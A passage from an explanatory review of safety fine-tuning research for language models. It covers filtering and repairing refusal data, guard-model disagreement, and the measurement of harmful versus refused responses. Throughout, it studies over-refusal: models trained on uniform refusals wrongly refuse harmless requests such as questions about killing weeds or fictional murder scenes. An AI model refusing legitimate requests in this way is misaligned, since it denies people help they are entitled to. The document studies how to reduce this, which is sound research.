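| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.29% | 52.7% | 28.7% | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.35% | 38.2% | 9.6% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.16% | 35.1% | 9.1% | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 12.86% | 67.3% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 57.3% |
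| R1-Distill-7B | 2.93% | 57.0% | 40.2% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.48% | 52.3% | 27.1% | 67.7% | 67.6% |

ThinkSafe made every model safer with little or no loss in reasoning, and further tests on Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. In both families, the models that lost the most prompts tended to improve the least. Those models are also smaller and less capable, so the lost prompts may not have caused the weaker results. Lee and colleagues caution that the method depends on safety knowledge from earlier training, which a base model may lack.

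They also compared ThinkSafe with two methods that sample new responses throughout training. The table reports their safety average, the mean of the harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak and the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts. Lower is better. All three methods started from Qwen3-0.6B.

| Method | Does the method use the refusal instruction? | Safety average | Total time |
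|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 37.0% | 21.3 hours |
| On-policy self-distillation | Yes, for a second copy that supplies target probabilities | 28.9% | 37.2 hours |
| ThinkSafe | Yes, when generating the data | 29.65% | 3.05 hours |

GRPO also penalizes harmful responses, yet it left the model less safe, plausibly because the model produced too few refusals to reward when sampled without the instruction. The two methods that used the instruction reached similar safety averages, so getting the model to refuse may have mattered more here than penalizing harmful answers. But the comparison covers only one small model, and a different reward or a longer run could change the ranking.

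#### What happens without steering

To test the effect of steering, Lee and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt without the steering instruction. They kept a prompt only if the guard model judged all five responses safe, then trained on one of the five. Qwen3-8B's safety average, where lower is better, went from 19.6% before training to 21.3%, while ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5%.

The all-five rule removes most hard prompts. A prompt with acceptance rate a(x) is kept with probability a(x)⁵, which is 77% for a rate of 95%, 33% for 80% and 3% for 50%. The model therefore trains mainly on refusals it already gives reliably.

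The ordinary rule requires only one accepted response out of the five, so it would keep a prompt with a 50% acceptance rate 97% of the time. The experiment shows that unsteered sampling works badly with a very strict rule, but not how much steering would improve on the ordinary rule.

The all-five rule comes from SafeChain, a safety dataset whose reasoning and responses come from a larger teacher model. ThinkSafe uses SafeChain's prompts. If SafeChain's developers applied the rule to the teacher's responses, many of the hardest prompts would have been removed before ThinkSafe started. ThinkSafe's 0.16% loss for Qwen3-8B would then understate the share of prompts a developer would lose from a fresh collection of harmful prompts.

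### An audit under a narrower policy

The same model lost far more prompts when López-Ávila and colleagues applied steering to political persuasion. Their policy was to refuse requests for propaganda, manipulation or targeted persuasion but to answer factual questions about politics. They generated harmful prompts in stages, from subtopics to specific aims to requests written in the voices of 38 personas. Qwen3-8B then gave one steered response to each of 40,293 prompts, and WildGuard, another guard model, checked whether each response was a refusal.

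WildGuard accepted 32,284 responses as refusals, leaving 8,009 prompts (19.88%) without an accepted refusal. It classified the responses to 8,008 of these prompts as non-refusals, and its output for the remaining one couldn't be read. If a developer kept only the accepted pairs, every harmful prompt in the dataset would have a refusal, and the dataset wouldn't show that about a fifth of the original prompts were missing.

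The filters probably explain part of the difference from ThinkSafe's 0.16%. For harmful prompts, Llama-Guard-3 accepted any response it classified as safe, even if the model hadn't refused. WildGuard accepted only refusals, so a bland, balanced reply to a request for propaganda could pass Llama-Guard-3 but fail WildGuard.

The subject of the request also matters. Qwen3-8B didn't treat most of these political requests as harmful before training. López-Ávila and colleagues also note that Llama-Guard-3's election category covers only false information about electoral systems and processes, so a filter built on it could accept a manipulative essay as safe. The prompt would then count as covered, but the model would train on the behavior the policy forbids.

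#### Retrying with a stronger instruction

One repair, called Escalate, resamples each failed prompt with the standard instruction, then tries a stronger instruction, then resamples with the stronger one. After these retries, 79 prompts (0.20%) still had no accepted refusal. These 79 come from a separate build of the dataset with slightly more prompts, so they aren't necessarily among the original 8,009.

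The model was therefore capable of producing most of the missing refusals. In maths, by contrast, Ding and colleagues' Llama3-8B found no correct solution for 11% of its training questions after up to 128 unguided samples.

The stronger instruction may have contributed less than the drop from 8,009 to 79 suggests. The procedure appears to involve four attempts. If every prompt had an 80% chance of acceptance on each independent attempt, about 0.16% would remain uncovered after four, close to the actual figure. Prompts differ in their acceptance rates, so resampling alone would probably have left more uncovered. The logs don't record how many prompts each stage recovered, so the effect of the stronger instruction is unknown.

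#### Borrowing a refusal

Graft, the other repair, requires no new samples. It attaches an accepted refusal from another prompt to each prompt that failed. The attached text must contain a recognizable refusal and share few words with its original prompt, so that a refusal about one election isn't attached to a question about another. Developers can reuse the same refusal for several prompts. They can also combine the two repairs by retrying first and then grafting refusals onto the prompts that still fail.

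López-Ávila and colleagues use Graft only for refusals, because a helpful answer depends on what the prompt asks. A general statement that the model can't help with manipulation makes sense as a reply to many different requests, but an explanation of how Australia's border agency carried out a refugee policy answers only questions about that subject.

A borrowed refusal may still teach the model less than one written for the prompt. It can't explain what is wrong with the particular request, and any reasoning it includes is just as general. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals, the safety average worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% for R1-Distill-7B and from 19.1% to 33.7% for R1-Distill-8B, but improved slightly for Qwen3-0.6B, from 29.6% to 27.0%. These tests removed all the reasoning, so they only hint at how much worse general reasoning might be than reasoning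 written for the prompt.

#### What the audit leaves open

The audit measures how many prompts the data lost, but doesn't isolate how much losing them harmed the trained models. López-Ávila and colleagues don't rank the repairs by performance, and their figures show why a ranking would be premature. The table gives the share of political test prompts that each model refused after 12 passes over the training data, which also included 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers.

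| Model | Data repaired with Escalate | Data repaired with Graft |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 79.2% |

Retrying gave a higher refusal rate on one model and a much lower one on the other. The gap for Qwen3-8B is barely larger than the 4.1-point difference that changing the random seed produced elsewhere in the paper.

A direct test would be to train one model with the recovered prompts and another without them, then test both on new prompts like those the first attempt missed. Averaging over all harmful prompts could make the effect look small. If prompts of the missed kind made up a fifth of the test set and the refusal rate on them fell by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by only four.

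Training on refusals for nearly every prompt also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse nearly every test prompt. The Escalate data contained refusals for 99.8% of its prompts, but after four passes over that data alone, Qwen3-8B refused 84.75% of the 6,000 political test prompts.

Harmful prompts can also be missing because nobody wrote them. Prompt coverage doesn't detect this, because it measures only the prompts in the developer's collection, and it would stay at 100% if every short request were absent. Automatic generation tends to produce too many short prompts, so López-Ávila and colleagues set target lengths, ranging from two to four words to more than 15, and gave the longer ones more weight. A model trained on the resulting set refused more political prompts at every length than one trained on a separate set without length targets. The gap was largest on prompts of two to eight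 words and narrowed on those of more than 15 words, which were better represented in the separate set. The two training sets differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap.

### Replacing harmful answers instead of dropping them

More direct evidence on the value of hard prompts comes from Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*. They studied a different problem, the loss of safety when a developer fine-tunes a chat model on an ordinary task such as maths. Mixing in the original safety data would help, but most developers don't publish it. GR-SAP has the model recreate something similar:

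1. Tell the model that it has refused a request in a given area, such as fraud or self-harm, and have it repeat the request. Repeat this across 38 areas.
2. Remove duplicates, irrelevant requests and those with unusually high or low perplexity.
3. Have the model answer the remaining requests, and use WildGuard to find unsafe responses.
4. For each unsafe response, show the model the request again, state that it is harmful, and ask for a refusal. Replace the unsafe response with the new one.
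5. Mix the results into the ordinary training data, where they make up 10% of the examples.

Step 4 uses the same kind of steering as ThinkSafe, but only for prompts on which the model failed. Fang and colleagues compared it with deleting those prompts, as accepted-only training would. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models on five ordinary tasks. They then gave the models four sets of safety prompts and measured how often WildGuard classified the responses as unsafe.

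| Safety data mixed in | Llama 3: unsafe responses | OLMo 2: unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.73% | 0.60% |
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| All responses, including unsafe ones | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Unsafe responses excluded | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Unsafe responses revised | 0.58% | 0.50% |

For Llama 3, excluding the unsafe responses brought a reduction of one point, close to the variation between repeated runs. Replacing them with refusals brought a further reduction of 4.4 points and left the model safer than before fine-tuning, whereas excluding them left it less safe. OLMo 2 was already so safe that the choice made little difference.

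Filtering harmful answers out of the training data evidently doesn't teach the model to refuse the requests that led to them. Fang and colleagues argue that the failed prompts lie at the edge of what the model recognizes as harmful, while the model already handles the rest safely and has less to learn from them.

The comparison probably overstates the value of keeping hard prompts, because GR-SAP also samples them more often than they occur in the synthetic data. Unsafe responses usually made up less than 10% of that data, but the method draws half of its safety examples from revised versions of these responses when enough are available. On the maths tasks, this means up to about 360 revised refusals among 7,168 training examples.

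When the share of safety data rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of unsafe responses to WildJailbreak prompts after training on GSM8K unexpectedly rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data shifted the model too far from its original behavior. Another possibility is that the revised refusals to hard prompts ran out, so easy examples made up more of the larger set.

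The evaluation also leaves out over-refusal. Llama 3's accuracy on the ordinary tasks hardly changed, but those tasks contain few requests that could be mistaken for harmful ones. One request in the synthetic data asks for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Fang and colleagues present Llama 3's compliance as a safety failure, but many reviewers would consider the request harmless. If GR-SAP revises responses like that one, its safety gains may come partly from training the model to refuse legitimate requests.

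### When reviewers disagree

Guard models can disagree about whether a response is harmful. Fang and colleagues had WildGuard and Llama-Guard-3 judge the same Mistral-7B responses to four sets of safety prompts. On average, WildGuard labelled 37.25% of them harmful and Llama-Guard-3 labelled 23.60%. The gap was largest on prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, where WildGuard labelled 31.38% harmful and Llama-Guard-3 labelled 8.90%, so the two models disagreed on at least 22% of those responses. A developer who sampled one response per prompt and dropped those labelled harmful would keep 91% of the BeaverTails prompts with Llama-Guard-3 but only 69% with WildGuard.

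The choice of guard model mattered much less in ThinkSafe. When Lee and colleagues filtered the steered responses with WildGuard instead, Qwen3-8B's safety average was 5.05%, compared with 4.50% using Llama-Guard-3. There is little room for guard models to classify a plain refusal differently, so steering probably makes the filter's exact policy less important for clearly harmful prompts.

Responses labelled safe in one dataset can also be unsafe by another standard. Fang and colleagues mixed in BeaverTails data after removing every response labelled unsafe. WildGuard classified 31.60% of Llama 3's responses as unsafe, compared with 6.28% when they mixed in no safety data. They attribute the increase to low-quality or noisy examples. A difference between the dataset's labelling policy and WildGuard's could have the same effect, since training would then teach the model to give responses that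 WildGuard classifies as unsafe.

The effect of disagreement between human reviewers on coverage would depend on its cause. Suppose three reviewers must all approve a refusal, and each independently approves 70% of the refusals to a given prompt. All three approve 34% of the refusals, so the prompt loses about two-thirds of them. If eight refusals are sampled, the prompt still has a 97% chance of entering the data. Requiring only a majority raises the approval rate to 78%.

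Sampling more responses doesn't help when reviewers disagree about whether the model should refuse. If one reviewer accepts only refusals of the murder-scene request and another accepts only answers, no response satisfies both unless a partial answer is an acceptable compromise. The model can easily write either a refusal or an answer, but if approval must be unanimous, both are rejected. The developer then loses the prompts on which the policy is unclear. Maths has no real equivalent, because even a faulty answer key gives each problem one accepted answer.

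López-Ávila and colleagues deliberately included borderline prompts in their pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In one test prompt, the user asks the model to argue that Australia's border force acted maliciously in enforcing a refugee policy. Under the researchers' policy, the model should refuse, but a reviewer could reasonably treat the request as ordinary political opinion. They describe the boundary as a choice for whoever deploys the model. They didn't have several annotators review the data independently, nor did they measure agreement. We can't tell from WildGuard's verdicts alone how many of the 8,009 missing refusals came from a model that complied and how many came from responses that a human reviewer would have accepted.

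These causes call for different remedies. If the model complied, the developer can retry with a stronger instruction or borrow a refusal. If the guard model misjudged an acceptable response, the developer needs to correct the filter. If reviewers disagree about the request itself, someone has to clarify the policy before more sampling can help, because borrowing a refusal would train the model to refuse before anyone had decided that it should.

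## How refusals become uniform and spread to harmless requests

Even when a developer has an accepted refusal for nearly every harmful prompt, the responses in the training data may be too alike, because the same refusal can answer every prompt. A model can fit such data by learning one stock refusal and a few cues for when to use it, such as the word "kill". It may then refuse someone who asks how to kill weeds.

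### What refusals alone can teach

A model could follow any of three rules: refuse every request, refuse requests that sound dangerous, or refuse requests that are actually harmful. The table shows which rules fit all the training examples when every harmful prompt in the data sounds dangerous.

| Training data | Refuse everything | Refuse what sounds dangerous | Refuse what is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
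| Refusals of harmful prompts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Refusals, with answers to ordinary harmless prompts | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Refusals, with answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |

Training on refusals alone never penalizes the model for refusing too much, so the model could learn to refuse every request. A chat model may not go that far, because its earlier training has already taught it something about which requests are harmful.

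Uniform wording probably makes the problem worse. Every refusal that begins with the same apology trains the model to produce the same first tokens, and a response that opens with an apology rarely goes on to give the requested help. Training can easily reduce the loss by making that opening more likely, and the change can carry over to any prompt that resembles the training prompts.

### Refusal training on one topic

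In López-Ávila and colleagues' political-persuasion experiment, refusal training raised Qwen3-8B's political refusals from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also cut the model's unsafe responses to general harmful requests from 26.26% to 0.14%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 2% to 74%.

Other runs suggest that most of the improvement in general safety depended on this over-refusal. The table shows averages over two runs for each dataset after 12 passes. Each "paired" prompt is a harmless political question written to match a harmful request on the same subject.

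| Training data | Political prompts refused | Unsafe responses, general | XSTest safe prompts refused | Paired harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% | 63.6% |
| Refusals and the model's own harmless answers | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Refusals, harmless answers from outside and paired harmless prompts | 74.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

Adding harmless examples preserved most of the political refusals, but the rate of unsafe responses to general requests rose most of the way back to the untrained model's 26.26%. Refusals-only training had apparently made the model refuse more in general without teaching it much about other kinds of harm. The refusals-only runs used a more complete set of refusals than the other two, so the harmless examples may not explain the whole difference.

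#### Which harmless examples help

Over-refusal depends on where the harmless answers in the training data come from. López-Ávila and colleagues first used SafeChain's teacher-written responses to 5,000 prompts. They then had Qwen3-8B answer almost the same prompts and kept the answers that WildGuard confirmed were not refusals. After four passes, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with the outside answers and 5.2% with the model's own. When the refusal data also included borrowed refusals, the same change lowered over-refusal from 25.2% to 4.4%. The second comparison is stronger because changing the random seed moved XSTest scores by up to eight points in other runs.

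These comparisons changed both who wrote the answers and whether WildGuard checked them, and López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim to separate the two effects. One reason the writer might matter is that, on harmless examples, the loss penalizes the model for moving its token probabilities away from their original values. This protects the model's behavior in passages it would naturally produce if it wrote the text itself, but when another model wrote the text, some of that protection goes to passages it would rarely produce.

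Paired prompts address a narrower problem, the refusal of harmless questions on the same subjects as harmful requests. For each harmful political request, the researchers generated a factual question about the same event or institution. They added these factual questions to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 pairs built from separate prompts. Wrong refusals of harmless questions fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals of harmful requests fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. This means the model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless questions but failed to refuse 64 more harmful requests. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how serious the missed requests are.

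The benefit was largely limited to questions on the same subject as the pairs. In two other Qwen3-8B runs, adding paired prompts cut wrong refusals of paired harmless questions from 53.0% to 4.6% but left XSTest over-refusal at 13.2%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong refusals of the paired harmless questions fell from 82.0% to 28.7%.

To reduce over-refusal beyond politics, López-Ávila and colleagues generated 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about shooting in a video game. Adding them reduced over-refusal on XSTest. However, ten of the set's 18 prompt types match XSTest's own ten, so the improvement may be smaller on other harmless requests. The paper is also inconsistent about whether unsafe responses increased. According to the text, they became rarer, but according to a figure caption, they rose from near zero.

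### Training on the prompts a model fails

A developer could instead select harmful prompts by how often the model fails on them. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using adversarial prompts written to draw out harmful answers:

1. Draw 64 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and label each response by majority vote of three guard models.
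2. Drop prompts whose responses were all safe or all harmful.
3. Pair each remaining prompt with one of its safe responses, chosen at random.
4. Fine-tune on the half of these prompts with the highest rates of harmful responses.

The 8-billion-parameter model responded harmfully every time to only five prompts, so 99.9% of prompts had at least one accepted output. The selection removed the 2,607 prompts on which the model never failed. The hardest half of the remaining prompts still includes some that the model answered safely about 90% of the time. Many of these would be considered easy in maths training.

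Gupta and colleagues compared the hardest half with a random half of the same size. They also tried alternating the harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the same adversarial style, each paired with the model's own helpful answer. In the table, the "harmful" column shows the share of harmful responses to adversarial requests from WildJailbreak. The other columns show refusal rates on harmless prompts in an adversarial style and on ordinary harmless prompts.

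| Training data | 8B: harmful | 8B: adversarial style refused | 8B: ordinary refused | 3B: harmful | 3B: adversarial style refused | 3B: ordinary refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, with harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
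| Random half, with harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Safety training caused refusals to spread whichever half of the prompts the researchers used, so prompt difficulty wasn't the main cause. Additional fine-tuning wasn't the main cause either. At the larger model size, a control model trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts refused 32.4% of the harmless adversarial-style prompts, while the model trained on the hardest half refused 83.8%.

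Mixing in harmless prompts recovered part of the loss. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it reversed 57% of the increase in refusals of adversarial-style harmless prompts when the harmful prompts came from the hardest half, and 86% when they came from the random half. But the random-half mixture also lost more than half of the safety improvement. On a second set of harmful prompts, the model trained on that mixture gave harmful responses 4.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the untrained model.

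Each mixture produced more harmful responses than the corresponding model trained without harmless data, so Gupta and colleagues go too far in describing the mixtures as strictly better trade-offs than training on harmful prompts alone. The hardest prompts shifted the balance towards safety, and the random half towards helpfulness. A developer would need to decide how much each kind of error matters before choosing between them.

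#### Harmless prompts can drop out too

Gupta and colleagues drew four responses to each harmless prompt and removed the prompt if all four were refusals. This removed about 9% of the prompts for the larger model, which refused only 17.5% of the time on average. If every prompt had that same refusal rate, only 0.1% of prompts would have been removed. The refusals must therefore have been concentrated on the particular harmless prompts that the filter removed.

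The harmless prompts that the model refused would have taught it the most about answering such requests, but the filter kept mainly those it was already willing to answer. Filtering math solutions similarly favors problems the model can already solve. Missing answers to harmless prompts should be easier to obtain than missing proofs, because telling the model to help may be enough. López-Ávila and colleagues' retry procedure includes a version for harmless prompts.

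### What happens with a fixed refusal

Lee and colleagues found that DirectRefusal, the template-based method that made Qwen3-0.6B refuse most of XSTest's safe prompts, also caused severe over-refusal in larger models.

| Model and training | HarmBench: harmful responses | StrongREJECT: harmful responses | XSTest: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 68.4% | 66.5% | 5.2% |
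| Qwen3-0.6B, DirectRefusal | 43.9% | 11.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe | 40.4% | 33.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 52.7% | 36.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DirectRefusal | 38.5% | 5.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe | 28.7% | 9.6% | 2.0% |

At 4 billion parameters, DirectRefusal still raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 0.8% to 32.0%. Larger models may be better at distinguishing a harmful request from one that only resembles it.

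The smallest DirectRefusal model refused more than four-fifths of XSTest's safe prompts but gave harmful responses to 44% of HarmBench's harmful prompts. A generally cautious model would have refused both, so this one seems to have relied on cues that many of XSTest's safe prompts contain and many of HarmBench's harmful prompts lack.

ThinkSafe also preserves the model's reasoning and trains the model on its own answers to harmless prompts. Either could reduce over-refusal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the template.

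### Testing whether uniform wording is the cause

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran a more controlled test that changed only the form of the refusals. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 general instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. A model can't learn to refuse everything from this dataset, but it can still learn to refuse any request that sounds dangerous.

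Each refusal combined a stock statement, such as an apology, with an explanation of what was wrong with the request. A larger model edited the refusals to move, remove or replace one part while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The researchers started from base models so that earlier refusal behavior would not affect the results. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, XSTest and OKTest.

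| Form of the refusals in training | AdvBench: complied | MaliciousInstruct: complied | XSTest: answered | OKTest: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Explanation, then stock statement | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then explanation | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
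| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the statement raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 71%. Moving it to the end produced about two-thirds of that gain, even though the model still trained on the same refusal. Most of the statement's effect therefore came from its position at the start.

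The thank-you message provides the best evidence that uniformity matters. It contains no refusal, yet placing it before every explanation lowered the share of XSTest prompts answered from 71% to 44%. The model probably learned to treat the phrase as the start of an explanation of harm, so once it had written the phrase, it went on to give one.

Using 15 different refusal statements recovered half of the loss on XSTest and about three-quarters on OKTest. Uniform wording therefore accounts for much of the over-refusal in this experiment, although varied statements still did worse than none. Fifteen alternatives may be too few, or an early refusal may be harmful whatever its wording. Kim and Kim's explanations also worked better when they were specific. The model answered 80% of the XSTest prompts when an explanation named the requested action, compared with 66% when the explanation referred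 only to "this type of query".

#### Individual words as triggers

Kim and Kim also tested whether the model learns to associate the stock statement with particular words. They chose "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained one version of the model for each. In each version's training data, only refusals of requests containing that word began with the statement, or about 51 of the 256 refusals. They then tested each version on 50 harmless prompts for every word.

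The model trained with the stock statement on "shoot" requests answered 72% of harmless "shoot" prompts, while the other four versions answered 88% to 90%. For "steal", the targeted version answered 52% and the others 64% to 70%. For "money", the targeted version answered 36% and the others all answered 42%, compared with 60% for a model trained without stock statements. Most of the decline on "money" prompts was therefore not specific to the word, and the remaining six points amount to only three prompts.

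An analysis of the model's inputs gave similar results. Kim and Kim removed words from harmless XSTest prompts, measured the change in the model's uncertainty about its first token, and judged by hand whether the most influential words were relevant to the request. They were relevant in 78 of 79 cases for the model trained only on explanations, and in 7 cases for the model whose training data also included stock statements. In 48 of the second model's other cases, the most influential word merely sounded dangerous.

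The effect also appears without fine-tuning. The base Llama model answered 81% of XSTest's safe prompts when the refusals in its prompt examples contained only an explanation, and 52% when they also included a refusal statement.

Removing the statement raised compliance with harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral-7B, but average results on four harder safety benchmarks hardly changed. A developer who tries this with accepted-only training should also check the filter, because a guard model that recognizes refusals by their usual phrases might reject explanations without them, which would restore the uniformity the developer was trying to remove.

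#### Diversity and lasting safety

Uniform refusals may also make safety training easier to undo. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a "rebound" effect, in which a model resists changes to its output distribution. In the simplest case, where one token determines whether a response is safe and training on one token doesn't directly affect others, the rebound is proportional to

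$$R=-s\sum_i u_i^2+(1-s)\sum_j v_j^2$$

Here, s is the probability of a safe response, u_i is each safe token's share of the safe probability, and v_j is each unsafe token's share of the unsafe probability. A negative R pushes the model back towards unsafe responses. If s is 0.95 and there are ten equally likely unsafe tokens, R is −0.945 with one safe opening but only −0.09 with ten equally likely safe openings. Concentrating the same safe probability in one opening therefore makes the push towards unsafe responses about ten times as strong.

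Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with the same harmful prompts and four sets of responses:

- one fixed refusal for every prompt
- ten refusal sentences, chosen at random
- safe responses that Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt
- those responses rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic and technical

Models trained on the more varied sets reached higher safety rates and lost safety more slowly when the researchers trained them further, whether on unsafe responses or on ordinary instructions. These results, from three random seeds, agree with the theory, but the third and fourth sets also contain more specific information about each prompt, so variety may not be the only cause. The safety tests used the same prompts as the training data, and the researchers didn't measure over-refusal in this experiment. The experiment supports using more varied refusals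 to make safety last longer, but the evidence about harmless requests comes from Kim and Kim's experiment.

### Accepting safe answers as well as refusals

A model trained on refusals written in ten styles still learns only to refuse. Many requests can be safely answered in part, for example with general information that leaves out the dangerous details. A filter that accepts only refusals discards these partial answers and trains the model to refuse such requests entirely.

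*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which focuses on the model's response rather than on whether the request should be answered. It uses reinforcement learning to penalize responses that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and to reward other responses for being helpful. A helpful response can be a full answer, a limited one, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative.

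OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and compared it with refusal-based training, both in released models and in a controlled experiment. It reports that models trained with this method were safer, especially on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, that their unsafe responses were less severe, and that they were substantially more helpful. The controlled experiment is more informative because the released models differed in many other ways. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and its results don't show how well training only on accepted outputs would work with the same standard.

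A developer using accepted-only training could start by accepting any safe response, but this wouldn't help much by itself if the model almost always writes a plain refusal. In the earlier invented example, a steered model offered a safe alternative in 8% of its responses and 10% of its accepted outputs. If the developer drew eight responses per prompt and kept the most helpful safe one, the share of prompts whose kept response offers an alternative would rise from 10% to about 49%.

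This selection relies more heavily on the safety filter. A response that seems especially helpful may contain harmful content the filter missed, and drawing more samples makes such mistakes more likely. OpenAI's approach also depends on its safety judgments, but its penalties can make detected violations less likely, which accepted-only training can't do directly.

### Measuring safety and refusal separately

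Accepting safe answers also means that a safety test should count harmful responses, not just refusals. Suppose one model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other five harmfully. A second model refuses 40, gives safe but useful responses to 58, and answers two harmfully. A test that measured only refusal rate would favor the first model, even though the second gives fewer harmful responses.

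In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of harmful responses and the rate of compliance didn't consistently move together. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, then tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. They used Llama-Guard-3 to classify whether each response was harmful, and a separate classifier for whether the model had complied. The choice of measure could therefore change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe.

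The agreement was much closer in López-Ávila and colleagues' refusal experiments. In runs that included harmless answers from SafeChain, the correlation between unsafe responses and refusals across training was about −0.99. When a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, the two measures have little room to diverge. Within a run, though, the refusal rate varied by about 18 percentage points on average and the unsafe rate by only 11, so Llama-Guard-3 must have classified some of the responses that replaced refusals as safe.

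A response can also be neither a refusal nor a meaningful answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety prompts with single letters. Llama-Guard-3 labelled many of these responses unsafe, although they gave the user no harmful help. The models had learned a narrow output format and used it on prompts it didn't suit, much as refusal training can lead a model to give a stock apology to harmless requests. Developers therefore need to check whether responses make sense, as well as whether they are harmful or refusals. They should also measure refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts.

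### When narrowing is wanted

For clearly harmful requests, a narrow range of responses can be desirable. Even one harmful response in a thousand tries is a failure, so the developer wants pass@k for harmful answers to stay near zero even when k is large. In maths, by contrast, a correct solution that rare adds to coverage and may be worth preserving.

A low rate per response may not achieve this. If q is the unsafe rate per response, the chance of at least one unsafe response in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)^k, the same formula as for a prompt's chance of entering the training data.

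López-Ávila and colleagues measured a 0.14% rate of unsafe responses after refusal-only training. At that rate, a thousand independent tries would produce at least one unsafe response about 75% of the time, and the chance reaches 50% after about 495 tries. The untrained model, with a rate of 26.26%, passes 50% after three tries.

The calculation applies most directly to prompts drawn at random from the same mixture as the tests. Repeating a single prompt could give a very different result. If the model always responded unsafely to 0.14% of prompts and safely to the rest, repeating a randomly chosen prompt a thousand times would still give only a 0.14% chance of seeing an unsafe response.

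To keep the chance of at least one unsafe response below 1% over a thousand independent tries, the unsafe rate would have to be about 0.001% or lower. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 independent responses, none of them unsafe. López-Ávila and colleagues' three general safety sets contain 2,915 prompts in total. Even if that many independent responses were all judged safe and the guard model made no mistakes, the result would only rule out unsafe rates above about 0.1%.
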